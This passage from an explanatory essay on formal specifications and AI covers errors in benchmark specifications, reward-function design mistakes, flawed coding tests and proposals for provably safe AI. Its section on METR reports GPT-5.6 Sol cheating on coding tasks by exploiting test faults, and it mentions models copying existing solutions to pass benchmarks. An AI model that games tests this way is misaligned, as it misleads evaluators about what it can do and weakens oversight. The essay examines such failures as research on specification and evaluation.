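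Newer models do better, at least on short programming tasks. Sosso and colleagues report that their agents wrote a valid specification in at least one of several runs for 87.0% to 98.8% of CLEVER's tasks. A single run over all the tasks produced valid specifications for 75% to 98% of them. The agents themselves decided what was valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's decisions.

A proof of equivalence with a sound official specification is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on an AI judge. Over three runs, Claude produced such a proof for 65 of the 80 tasks with sound specifications (81%). GPT-5.4 did so for 58 and Kimi for 44, with two runs each. But this measure undercounts valid specifications, because some English descriptions have more than one reasonable reading. One requires dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy but leaves unclear whether a month can have a single digit.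 In 13 tasks, Claude's specifications never matched the official one even though both were defensible. Claude judged that it had written a valid specification for 78 of the 80 tasks, so its true success rate on them is probably between 81% and 98%.

AI systems can also look for errors in specifications that people wrote. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, most of them from places where someone had already reported errors. They asked about six kinds of error for each problem. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It did worst on errors in the English problem, and only slightly better on mistranslated goals and assumptions.

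The agents in the CLEVER audit were much more precise. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the 81 tasks with a faulty specification or definition and only 8 of the 80 sound ones, so about 90% of the tasks it flagged were faulty. The model was newer, but it also had a better method. It had written its own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the task's, and a failed proof often leads to a specific input on which the two differ.

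That precision also depends on the share of statements that are faulty. Suppose GPT-5.4 checked 1,000 statements, only 50 of them faulty, with the same error rates. It would flag about 47 of the faulty statements and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so two out of three alarms would be false. People would still have to check 142 statements, instead of all 1,000.

The error rates are uncertain because the list of faulty tasks came from Claude's runs. The CLEVER team confirmed the reported faults, but this doesn't show that the other 80 specifications are correct. A faulty specification would be counted as correct if every agent missed the error, and AI systems trained on similar data may well miss some of the same errors.

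### What attempts at proof reveal

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly have AI provers try to prove or disprove its statements. When a prover succeeds on an open problem, someone checks whether the statement correctly formalizes the problem. According to *Formal Conjectures*, these checks mainly find misformalizations. A short proof of a problem that has been open for decades is a good reason to suspect an error in the formal statement.

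Erdős problem 124 is a less clear case. In 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the collection's Lean statement of the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, which proved it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the problem was misformalized in a way that made it weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, however, the Lean statement mistakenly contained an extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

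An unwanted assumption H makes a theorem weaker, because "if H, then P" is a weaker claim than P. But if a proof of P never uses H, the proof still works after H is deleted from the statement. So if the extra assumption was the only fault, Aristotle proved what the statement's author had meant to write. The account by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, implies that Aristotle solved an easier problem than Erdős had in mind.

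Both accounts could be right if the statement had a second fault that deleting the assumption would not have repaired. For instance, the published text may have differed from what Erdős intended, as the text of problem 728 did. The people who maintain the Lean statement are probably the better source on what was in it, but their account doesn't establish what Erdős meant.

Alexeev's work with Aristotle also exposed simpler errors. In problem 480, somebody had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Trying to formalize a problem can also improve its English statement. Problem 978 asks whether a certain kind of formula has infinitely many values that aren't divisible by a high power of any prime. After repeated attempts to formalize it in Lean, the published question gained several conditions.

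A statement that has been through this process can be valuable when somebody announces a major result. The collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture when Alpöge announced his counterexample, and a Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample disproves the conjecture as stated there. OpenAI used the collection's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, with minor adaptations, for its announced proof. People wrote these statements before anyone had the results, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit the proofs.

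The high error rates in the other audits are partly due to how the benchmarks were made. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that AI systems produced most benchmarks by translating problems in bulk, and most of the statements had not been proved when the benchmarks were released. Engineers who spend months on the specification of one important system would presumably make fewer errors per line. But benchmark statements are much easier to write than most specifications, because each is only a few lines long and has a fairly precise English original. Many of the errors have since been fixed. Corrected versions of miniF2F are available, and CLEVER is being corrected.

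This kind of repair works best for open problems, because people expect them to be hard and get suspicious when a proof comes easily. People aren't surprised when an AI system proves a program correct, so they have no particular reason to recheck the specification.

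## Reward functions and automated tests as specifications for AI

Few AI systems are trained on Lean statements, but many learn from another kind of formal specification. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours, a program called the reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use automated tests to train and grade models that write code. Reward functions and tests are rarely called formal specifications by the people who write them, but they qualify because they are programs, and a computer interprets a program in only one way.

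A test suite works much like the specifications for sorting. A program meets it by passing every test, whatever the program does with untested inputs. A reward function ranks behaviours instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. The system gets a positive or negative reward after each step, and the return is the sum of these rewards over a whole run. Luck can affect the outcome, so training aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

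### A car that crashes on one drive in ten

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, imagine a self-driving car that gets 10 points for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Suppose that the car will never do better than one crash in ten drives. The expected return for setting out is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

Driving therefore scores better than staying parked, although hardly anyone would want this car on the road.

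If the designer doubles the penalty for crashing, setting out scores 9 − 10 = −1 and the car stays parked, as it should. But a different car, which could become safe with practice, may also stay parked and never get that practice. To prevent this, the designer deducts 5 points for staying parked. The first car then scores best by driving slowly round the car park all day, which avoids both penalties but takes nobody anywhere.

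| Reward function | Drive to the destination | Stay parked | Circle the car park | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for arriving, −50 for crashing | 4 | 0 | 0 | Drive |
| Crash penalty raised to −100 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Park or circle |
| Also −5 for staying parked | −1 | −5 | 0 | Circle |

The larger crash penalty also permits dangerous driving. If a car crashes with probability p, driving scores higher on average than parking when 10(1 − p) > 100p, that is, when p is below 1/11. A car that crashes on one drive in twelve would still drive. To keep the car parked unless its crash risk is below one in a million, the designer would need a penalty of about 10 million points.

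### Why searching for high scores finds errors

Ordinary use can miss a specification error for years. If one possible behaviour in 10,000 gets a far higher score than it deserves, somebody who tries ten behaviours at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A program that tries 100,000 behaviours and keeps the best-scoring one has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰), and it will keep it because the score is so high. The AI judge that had to assess 128 translations of each problem was unreliable for the same reason.

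Real training usually starts from behaviours that already score fairly well and changes them gradually, so it can miss an isolated loophole. It can also reach a loophole much sooner than random search would if every small step towards it raises the score.

Training mainly exposes errors in which the reward function overrates a behaviour, because the system moves towards that behaviour and the result can be conspicuous. If the function underrates a good behaviour, the system doesn't learn it, and the designer may conclude that the task is too hard.

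Designers can also search for errors in a reward function. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method for finding driving situations in which the current reward function may lead to bad behaviour. In one situation, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, the kind of situation that a simple measure of difficulty rates as easy. In tests with a simulated designer, the method led to better reward functions than picking situations at random or by difficulty.

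### Reward functions in driving research

The first reward function in the car example is no worse than many that researchers have published. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of the papers, they could calculate the scores of a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This can happen, for instance, if the points for progress before the crash outweigh the penalty for crashing.

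Knox and his co-authors calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored driving below staying parked. With rewards of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, the two options score equally at five successful drives per crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. Even under the strictest of the nine published functions, driving could score as well as staying parked with 2,000 times as many crashes as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

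These results were probably less serious in practice than they sound. The systems were research projects, and one was for a racing game. A reward function that penalizes crashes too lightly can still train a careful driver, because arriving safely normally scores higher than driving riskily. The error matters when the car has no safe way to arrive and must choose between a risky drive and not driving.

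There is also a case for mild penalties, because harsh ones can teach a car early in its training not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. All eight teams that described their design process to them had instead adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers paid too little attention to designing rewards.

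### What experts get wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people, mostly graduate students, design rewards. All had experience or training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train a simulated creature in a game called Hungry Thirsty. The creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to maximise the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

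Participants had to choose rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. An easy correct answer was to give 1 point whenever the creature wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added other incentives, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task.

One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. The ranking looks sensible, but the creature does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. A rough calculation shows why, for a grid where the food is nine steps from the water:

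- On the way to the food, the creature is only hungry, so it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points.
- It then eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns about 10 points.
- It walks back hungry and thirsty, which costs 9 points.

The trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 points per step. A creature that stays at the water gets 0.3 points for every step on which it isn't thirsty. The trip is also a lucky one, since the creature has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty.

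This participant had rated how good each state was on its own, and 83% of the experts said something similar at some point. Training maximises the sum of the rewards, so a mildly rewarded state can yield the highest total if the creature can stay in it indefinitely. People made a similar mistake in temporal logic when they left out "always" and wrote a formula about a single moment when they meant a whole run.

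In the easier case, with food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the designs worked, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had argued in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that people write a reward function with particular situations in mind, so it is only evidence of what they want and may be a poor guide in other situations.

A professional would have more than an hour to notice a creature that never eats. But real tasks rarely have only four numbers to set or such a simple correct answer.

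### More recent studies

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed fifteen people, most of whom had no training in AI, videos of a robot or a self-driving car and asked them to write specifications meant to produce the same behaviour. The participants wrote some as reward functions and some as goals, which were lists of facts that had to be true at the end. They got 53% of the reward functions and 82% of the goals wrong.

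Many of the wrong goals included facts that were true only for a while. For example, if a robot carried a suitcase across a room and put it down, a participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal. Five participants then saw videos that showed when each fact stopped being true, and the error rates were 33% for rewards and 27% for goals. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

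These beginners and Booth's experts both got 53% of their reward functions wrong, but the match is a coincidence because their tasks differed. The beginners had to reproduce one behaviour in a predictable setting, whereas the experts' designs had to work for every position of the food and water. Another 15 people read specifications and picked the matching video out of three, and were right more than 90% of the time. As in the experiments with temporal logic, people found reading specifications easier than writing them, although choosing from three videos is an easy test of reading.

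Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates a harder task: setting eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The practitioners saw pairs of video clips, an expert's preference in each pair, and the return each clip received under their current weights. Six of the 11 also saw a single score, from −1 to 1, for how well the rankings from their weights matched the expert's preferences. If the rankings match on 12 of 15 pairs and are reversed on 3, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

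The researchers then trained spacecraft with the final reward functions. Spacecraft trained with functions from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other group. But the second average comes from only five people, and its standard error is 20 percentage points. This is possible only if one person's spacecraft landed nearly every time and those of the other four almost never did. The participants couldn't train a spacecraft during the study, so they lacked the most obvious way to discover a mistake. Still, those without the score had changed their weights 50 times on average.

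The score can be used to validate a specification without writing a better one, since the expert only has to say which of two clips is preferable. It can't detect a fault that none of the clips shows.

### Reward functions written by language models

Language models now write reward functions too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, compares methods for doing this. In these methods, a model proposes a reward function, a simulated robot trains with it, and the model revises the function after feedback on the result. Reward functions made this way typically beat human-written ones on benchmarks.

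Robots with high benchmark scores did not always do what people would want. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each robot did the task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 policies (trained ways of behaving) for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine got more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

That alone is weak evidence that high scores came from odd behaviour. The raters gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of their 73 ratings on this benchmark, so the low-scoring robots looked unnatural too. The researchers' second test is more convincing. They programmed one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both scored about as well as the nine. This shows that the benchmark's own reward function was at fault, regardless of what the language models had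 written.

Watching the robots doesn't always reveal a fault either. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see in a video. On the benchmark that included this task, the raters' judgments of whether a robot had succeeded correlated only weakly with the official score (0.36), compared with 0.78 for simple tasks with a robot arm.

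### Coding tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code to fix it. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. Some of the tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

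| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. This name did not appear in the description, so a model could fix the fault properly and still fail the tests. In another, the tests came from a change that fixed three faults, but the description covered only one.

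The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Overly strict tests cause failures, so they are bound to be common in such a sample. The audit is also weak evidence about tests that are too loose, since models tend to pass those. If all the other problems were sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. That is still high, because three experts had reviewed each candidate problem in 2024 to remove this kind of flaw.

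OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

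This audit did find tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI agents did so for 4.1%. Again, the true figures could be higher, because nobody closely reviewed the tasks that the filter had let through.

The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Loose tests would explain some of these passes, but there are too few to explain them all. A model can also pass an unreasonably strict test by guessing the missing detail or by having seen the original solution. OpenAI had found signs of this in the older benchmark, where its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models,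 had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after discovering that some models copied existing solutions.

The faults these audits found make a score hard to interpret, but they would do more damage in training. A model trained on tests that are too strict would learn to guess arbitrary details, and one trained on tests that are too loose could learn that a partial fix is enough.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

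The evaluation organisation METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

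METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
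|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three rows show the same model behaviour and differ only in whether somebody overrules the automatic result when the model got it by cheating. If METR missed any successful cheating, those attempts count as successes in every row, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

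METR considers none of the three estimates in the table robust, and its tasks can't measure such long time horizons reliably, so the table doesn't show that cheating made the model 24 times as capable. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so the same model might cheat more often or less often in ordinary use. OpenAI had the right to review METR's findings before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

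### A wrong objective or a wrongly learned one

A trained system may misbehave because of a specification error, meaning that the specification permitted something its author didn't intend. It may also misbehave because it learned to pursue something other than what was specified, even if the specification was correct.

Suppose that a delivery robot gets a point for each parcel it takes to the right address, and that in training the right address always had a green door. The robot may have learned to look for green doors. If so, it will take the parcel to the wrong house in a street where the right door is blue. The reward function is correct, since it would give no point for that delivery, but the robot couldn't learn from its training examples whether the address or the colour of the door mattered. It needs training in streets where the right door isn't always green, rather than a new reward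 function.

One way to tell the two failures apart is to score the unwanted behaviour with the original specification. The specification is wrong if the unwanted behaviour scores at least as well as the intended behaviour; otherwise, the fault lies in what the system learned. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar check, comparing the score of a bad run with that of the same run minus the bad part. Researchers don't always publish enough information for this. Of eight driving papers whose reward functions contained hints about how to drive, only three reported the returns their cars achieved.

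The parked car shows that whether the fault is in the specification or in the learning can depend on what the system is capable of. A car that could learn to drive safely would eventually score nearly 10 per trip. If it stays parked for a score of 0 because it never got the practice, the fault is in the learning, because the reward function ranks safe driving first. For the car that will always crash on one drive in ten, circling has the best available score after the last change, so the fault is in the specification.

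A correct specification also doesn't determine what a system will learn. Booth and colleagues trained creatures with the same reward function but different learning algorithms. The reward function was correct at least for the easy placements of food and water. With one algorithm, the creature avoided hunger on about 232,000 of a million steps, and with another on only 107 steps. The gap was smaller but still large in thirty further runs with each algorithm. An ordinary program can be proved to meet its specification, whereas training only makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

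Both failures may have played a part in METR's results. Where the automated tests accepted work that hadn't been done, they were too loose, which is a specification error. But this doesn't explain why the model tried to cheat. Its training may have rewarded passing tests by any means, which would be a second specification error. Or the training may have penalised cheating, and the model learned to pass tests by any means anyway. METR's time-horizon estimates can't distinguish between these explanations. Better tests would reject the cheating that METR found, but they wouldn't show what the model will do when it finds another gap in the tests.

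## Proposals to secure AI behaviour by formal specification

Passing a test is weak evidence of how an AI system will behave in untested situations. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to come with proofs that cover every situation. Each proof needs a statement to prove, so the proof's usefulness depends on who writes the statement and how people check that it's the right one.

### Programs that carry proofs

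In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof of their safety. The hardware would first check the proof against a formal specification. AI systems could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A complete checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python. Users would have to trust the checker, the hardware and the specification, but not the AI system that wrote the proof.

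Tegmark and Omohundro think large neural networks are too messy inside for anyone to prove much about them. They propose that neural networks discover how to do a task, and that other AI tools turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code. Generally, only the code would then be put to use.

People would still write the specifications, with AI systems helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. Society would agree on safety standards, roughly as it does for new drugs. Further rules, such as a voting procedure, would control how people can change those standards.

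They admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalize, and suggest starting with easier requirements. One is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to specify. They also mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock that opened only for that code would still satisfy their kind of specification. So would a computer that let in a fraudster who had talked an employee into revealing a password, because the specification covers only the credentials, although the owner also cares about who is using them.

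Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI system may find it. In principle, a property with no proof can indeed be violated if the machine's behaviour has been described completely, because if the property holds, checking every reachable state would prove it. But a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

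### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combine this proposal with several related ones. Their 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. They begin from the limits of testing. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The framework has three parts:

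- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model can allow a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier then checks that the system is safe whatever people do within that range. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. If the model lets pedestrians step off the kerb at any moment, a verified car will have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement. Designers can avoid this by assuming that pedestrians usually look first, but then the proof doesn't cover those who don't.

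In this framework, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | How people specify safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | They don't |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions |
| 2 | People write rules in ordinary language, and an AI system interprets them |
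| 3 | People write formal specifications of a few manageable properties |
| 4 | People write logical formulas in which neural networks supply some of the concepts |
| 5 | AI systems write the parts of a specification, and people audit them all |
| 6 | People write comprehensive formal specifications |
| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want, in every context |

Level 4 shows how an imprecise concept can enter a precise formula. A rule for a robot lawnmower might be

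`always(child-nearby → blade-stopped)`.

The formula has one meaning once someone has defined `child-nearby`. If a neural network determines this from camera images, a proof would show that the blade stops whenever the network classifies something as a nearby child, but not that it stops whenever a child is nearby.

Dalrymple and colleagues rely partly on outsiders, such as regulators, who could check a specification by reading and challenging it. AI systems could also criticise proposed specifications or find cases where two specifications conflict.

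They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A reward function with no upper limit always gives the system a reason to seek a higher score, whereas a system that meets a safety specification can stop. This removes some of the pressure that exposes errors in reward functions. But a system that also has a task to do may still search for the best plan permitted, and so find gaps in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a specification for a strong planner may have to be very accurate.

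### Can a proof reach the physical world?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can prove a real AI system safe. He adds that even such a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories seem to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. But they concede that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

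Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a broader objection. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs, and he distinguishes four things that verification has to connect:

- properties, which should always or never be true;
- the specification, which describes what the system does;
- the implementation, which does it;
- reality.

He considers each gap between them a serious difficulty for formal methods. In his view, a world model leaves the problem of reality unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather that time went to threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

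Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. One of their replies is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Somebody also has to estimate ε from experience. An estimate from ordinary situations may be too low, because a system that searches for plans the verifier accepts could choose plans that exploit the model's errors.

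They also argue that AI systems can threaten humanity only if they can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a hostile system needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The hostile system's predictions could also come from a neural network that nobody can understand, which would be little use to an auditor.

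The best reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down. How much this helps depends on whether readers can spot a false assumption. Most of the people who judged capture-the-flag specifications couldn't work out what a short list of rules allowed, and a model of a hospital or a power grid would be much longer. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a simpler backup controller if they appear. Monitoring can catch errors that nobody noticed beforehand, as long as the signs appear before the damage.

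The dispute over DNA shows how the choice of specification affects both the difficulty of the proof and the protection it gives. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any job that lacks a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a much easier goal, machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If that means refusing sequences on a list, a computer can check it by comparing strings of letters, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

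Hatfield-Dodds also considers the parameters of a neural network far too complicated to reason about. Even a small language model has billions of them, and computers store them as rounded numbers. In a common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. He warns that conclusions reached by treating the parameters as exact would be irrelevant.

The proposals mostly avoid this problem. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code, though Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues would also allow a verifier to check each of the system's outputs, regardless of how the system produced them. This is more promising, because an output such as a delivery schedule is much simpler than the network that produced it. But if the specification covers the output's effects,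 the verifier still needs a world model.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed these ideas with £59 million. Dalrymple was the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme, which has run since mid-2024. The original plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and health care, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Nine teams worked on applications. One set out to write safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

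In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon appear anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs.

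ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems such as power grids and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the agency's hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. In January, Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser, had already said that the science needed to make AI systems reliable probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure, so the next best thing is to control and mitigate the downsides, as Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports.

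ARIA's stated reasons for the change are about speed and politics, and it let the existing application projects finish, so the change does not show that the original plan was technically impossible. However, the programme began with power grids and clinical trials and has moved first to a field where specifications can be mostly about computers.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million. Three to six teams will build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building, one for the attack and one for reviewing the results. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof may fail in practice.

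ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed 31 October as the next deadline for proposals. In early December ARIA still promised on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". The programme ends in late 2027.

### Securing the software around an AI system

A more modest proposal is to verify the ordinary software around an AI system, but not the learned model. ARIA's possible targets include the software that runs AI models, the network defences of critical infrastructure, and proof checkers. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems.

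Suppose that an AI agent can reach the internet only through a filter, and L is a list of approved addresses. The specification is

for every message m, if the filter forwards m, then the destination of m is in L.

A proof of this has to describe the filter but can ignore the agent, including its billions of parameters and its goals, because the statement covers every message the agent could produce. The proof also needs no model of the outside world, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in all possible worlds at the top of their scale for world models.

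The filter can't stop an agent from doing damage through an approved address, for example by sending a customer a convincing lie through the company's own mail server. It also doesn't help if an administrator puts the wrong address on the approved list.

ARIA argues that defenders can eventually win in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to software. If software provably stays within a specification of its permitted behaviour, an attacker should have nothing left to find. This is true only if the specification permits nothing harmful and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. ARIA also estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success there would leave most of the cost, which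 comes from phishing, compromised suppliers and other routes.

Until recently, writing proofs took so much work that this alone was reason not to try. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI has greatly reduced that work. On the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, standard language models produced verified programs for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in a verification system for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. But one of those successes was the program that returned an empty list because its specification allowed it.

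### Memory safety and harm

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory that it has no right to use. Ignoring some details, the rule for a block of memory that starts at address s and is n bytes long is:

whenever the program uses address a in the block, s ≤ a < s + n, and the program hasn't yet released the block.

This rule is short and refers only to the machine. Breaking it is almost always a mistake, whether the program runs a pacemaker or a game. The same rule works for millions of programs. Language designers can build it into a compiler once, and if they get it wrong, some of the language's many users will probably notice.

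"Do not harm the user" is shorter in English, but it depends on a great deal outside the machine. Ammann suggests that a specification could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a chatbot, this might become

P(harm | answer) − P(harm | no answer) ≤ 0.001.

The formula has a single meaning only after someone defines harm and supplies a model for the two probabilities. Advice to take ibuprofen may help one person with a headache and injure another who has a stomach ulcer, so the model must include facts about each user that the chatbot may not know. The model must also predict what people will do with the advice, and over what period.

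Dalrymple and colleagues' way of modelling pedestrians doesn't work well for a chatbot's users. If the model allows every possible reaction, some user will react badly to any answer, so the chatbot can't say anything. If it allows only reasonable reactions, the guarantee doesn't cover the people who most need protection.

The formula would also be too easy to satisfy. A chatbot that never answers gets zero on the left side, even when a user describes heart attack symptoms and a warning could save their life. Someone could add a requirement to be helpful, but they would then have to specify helpfulness too.

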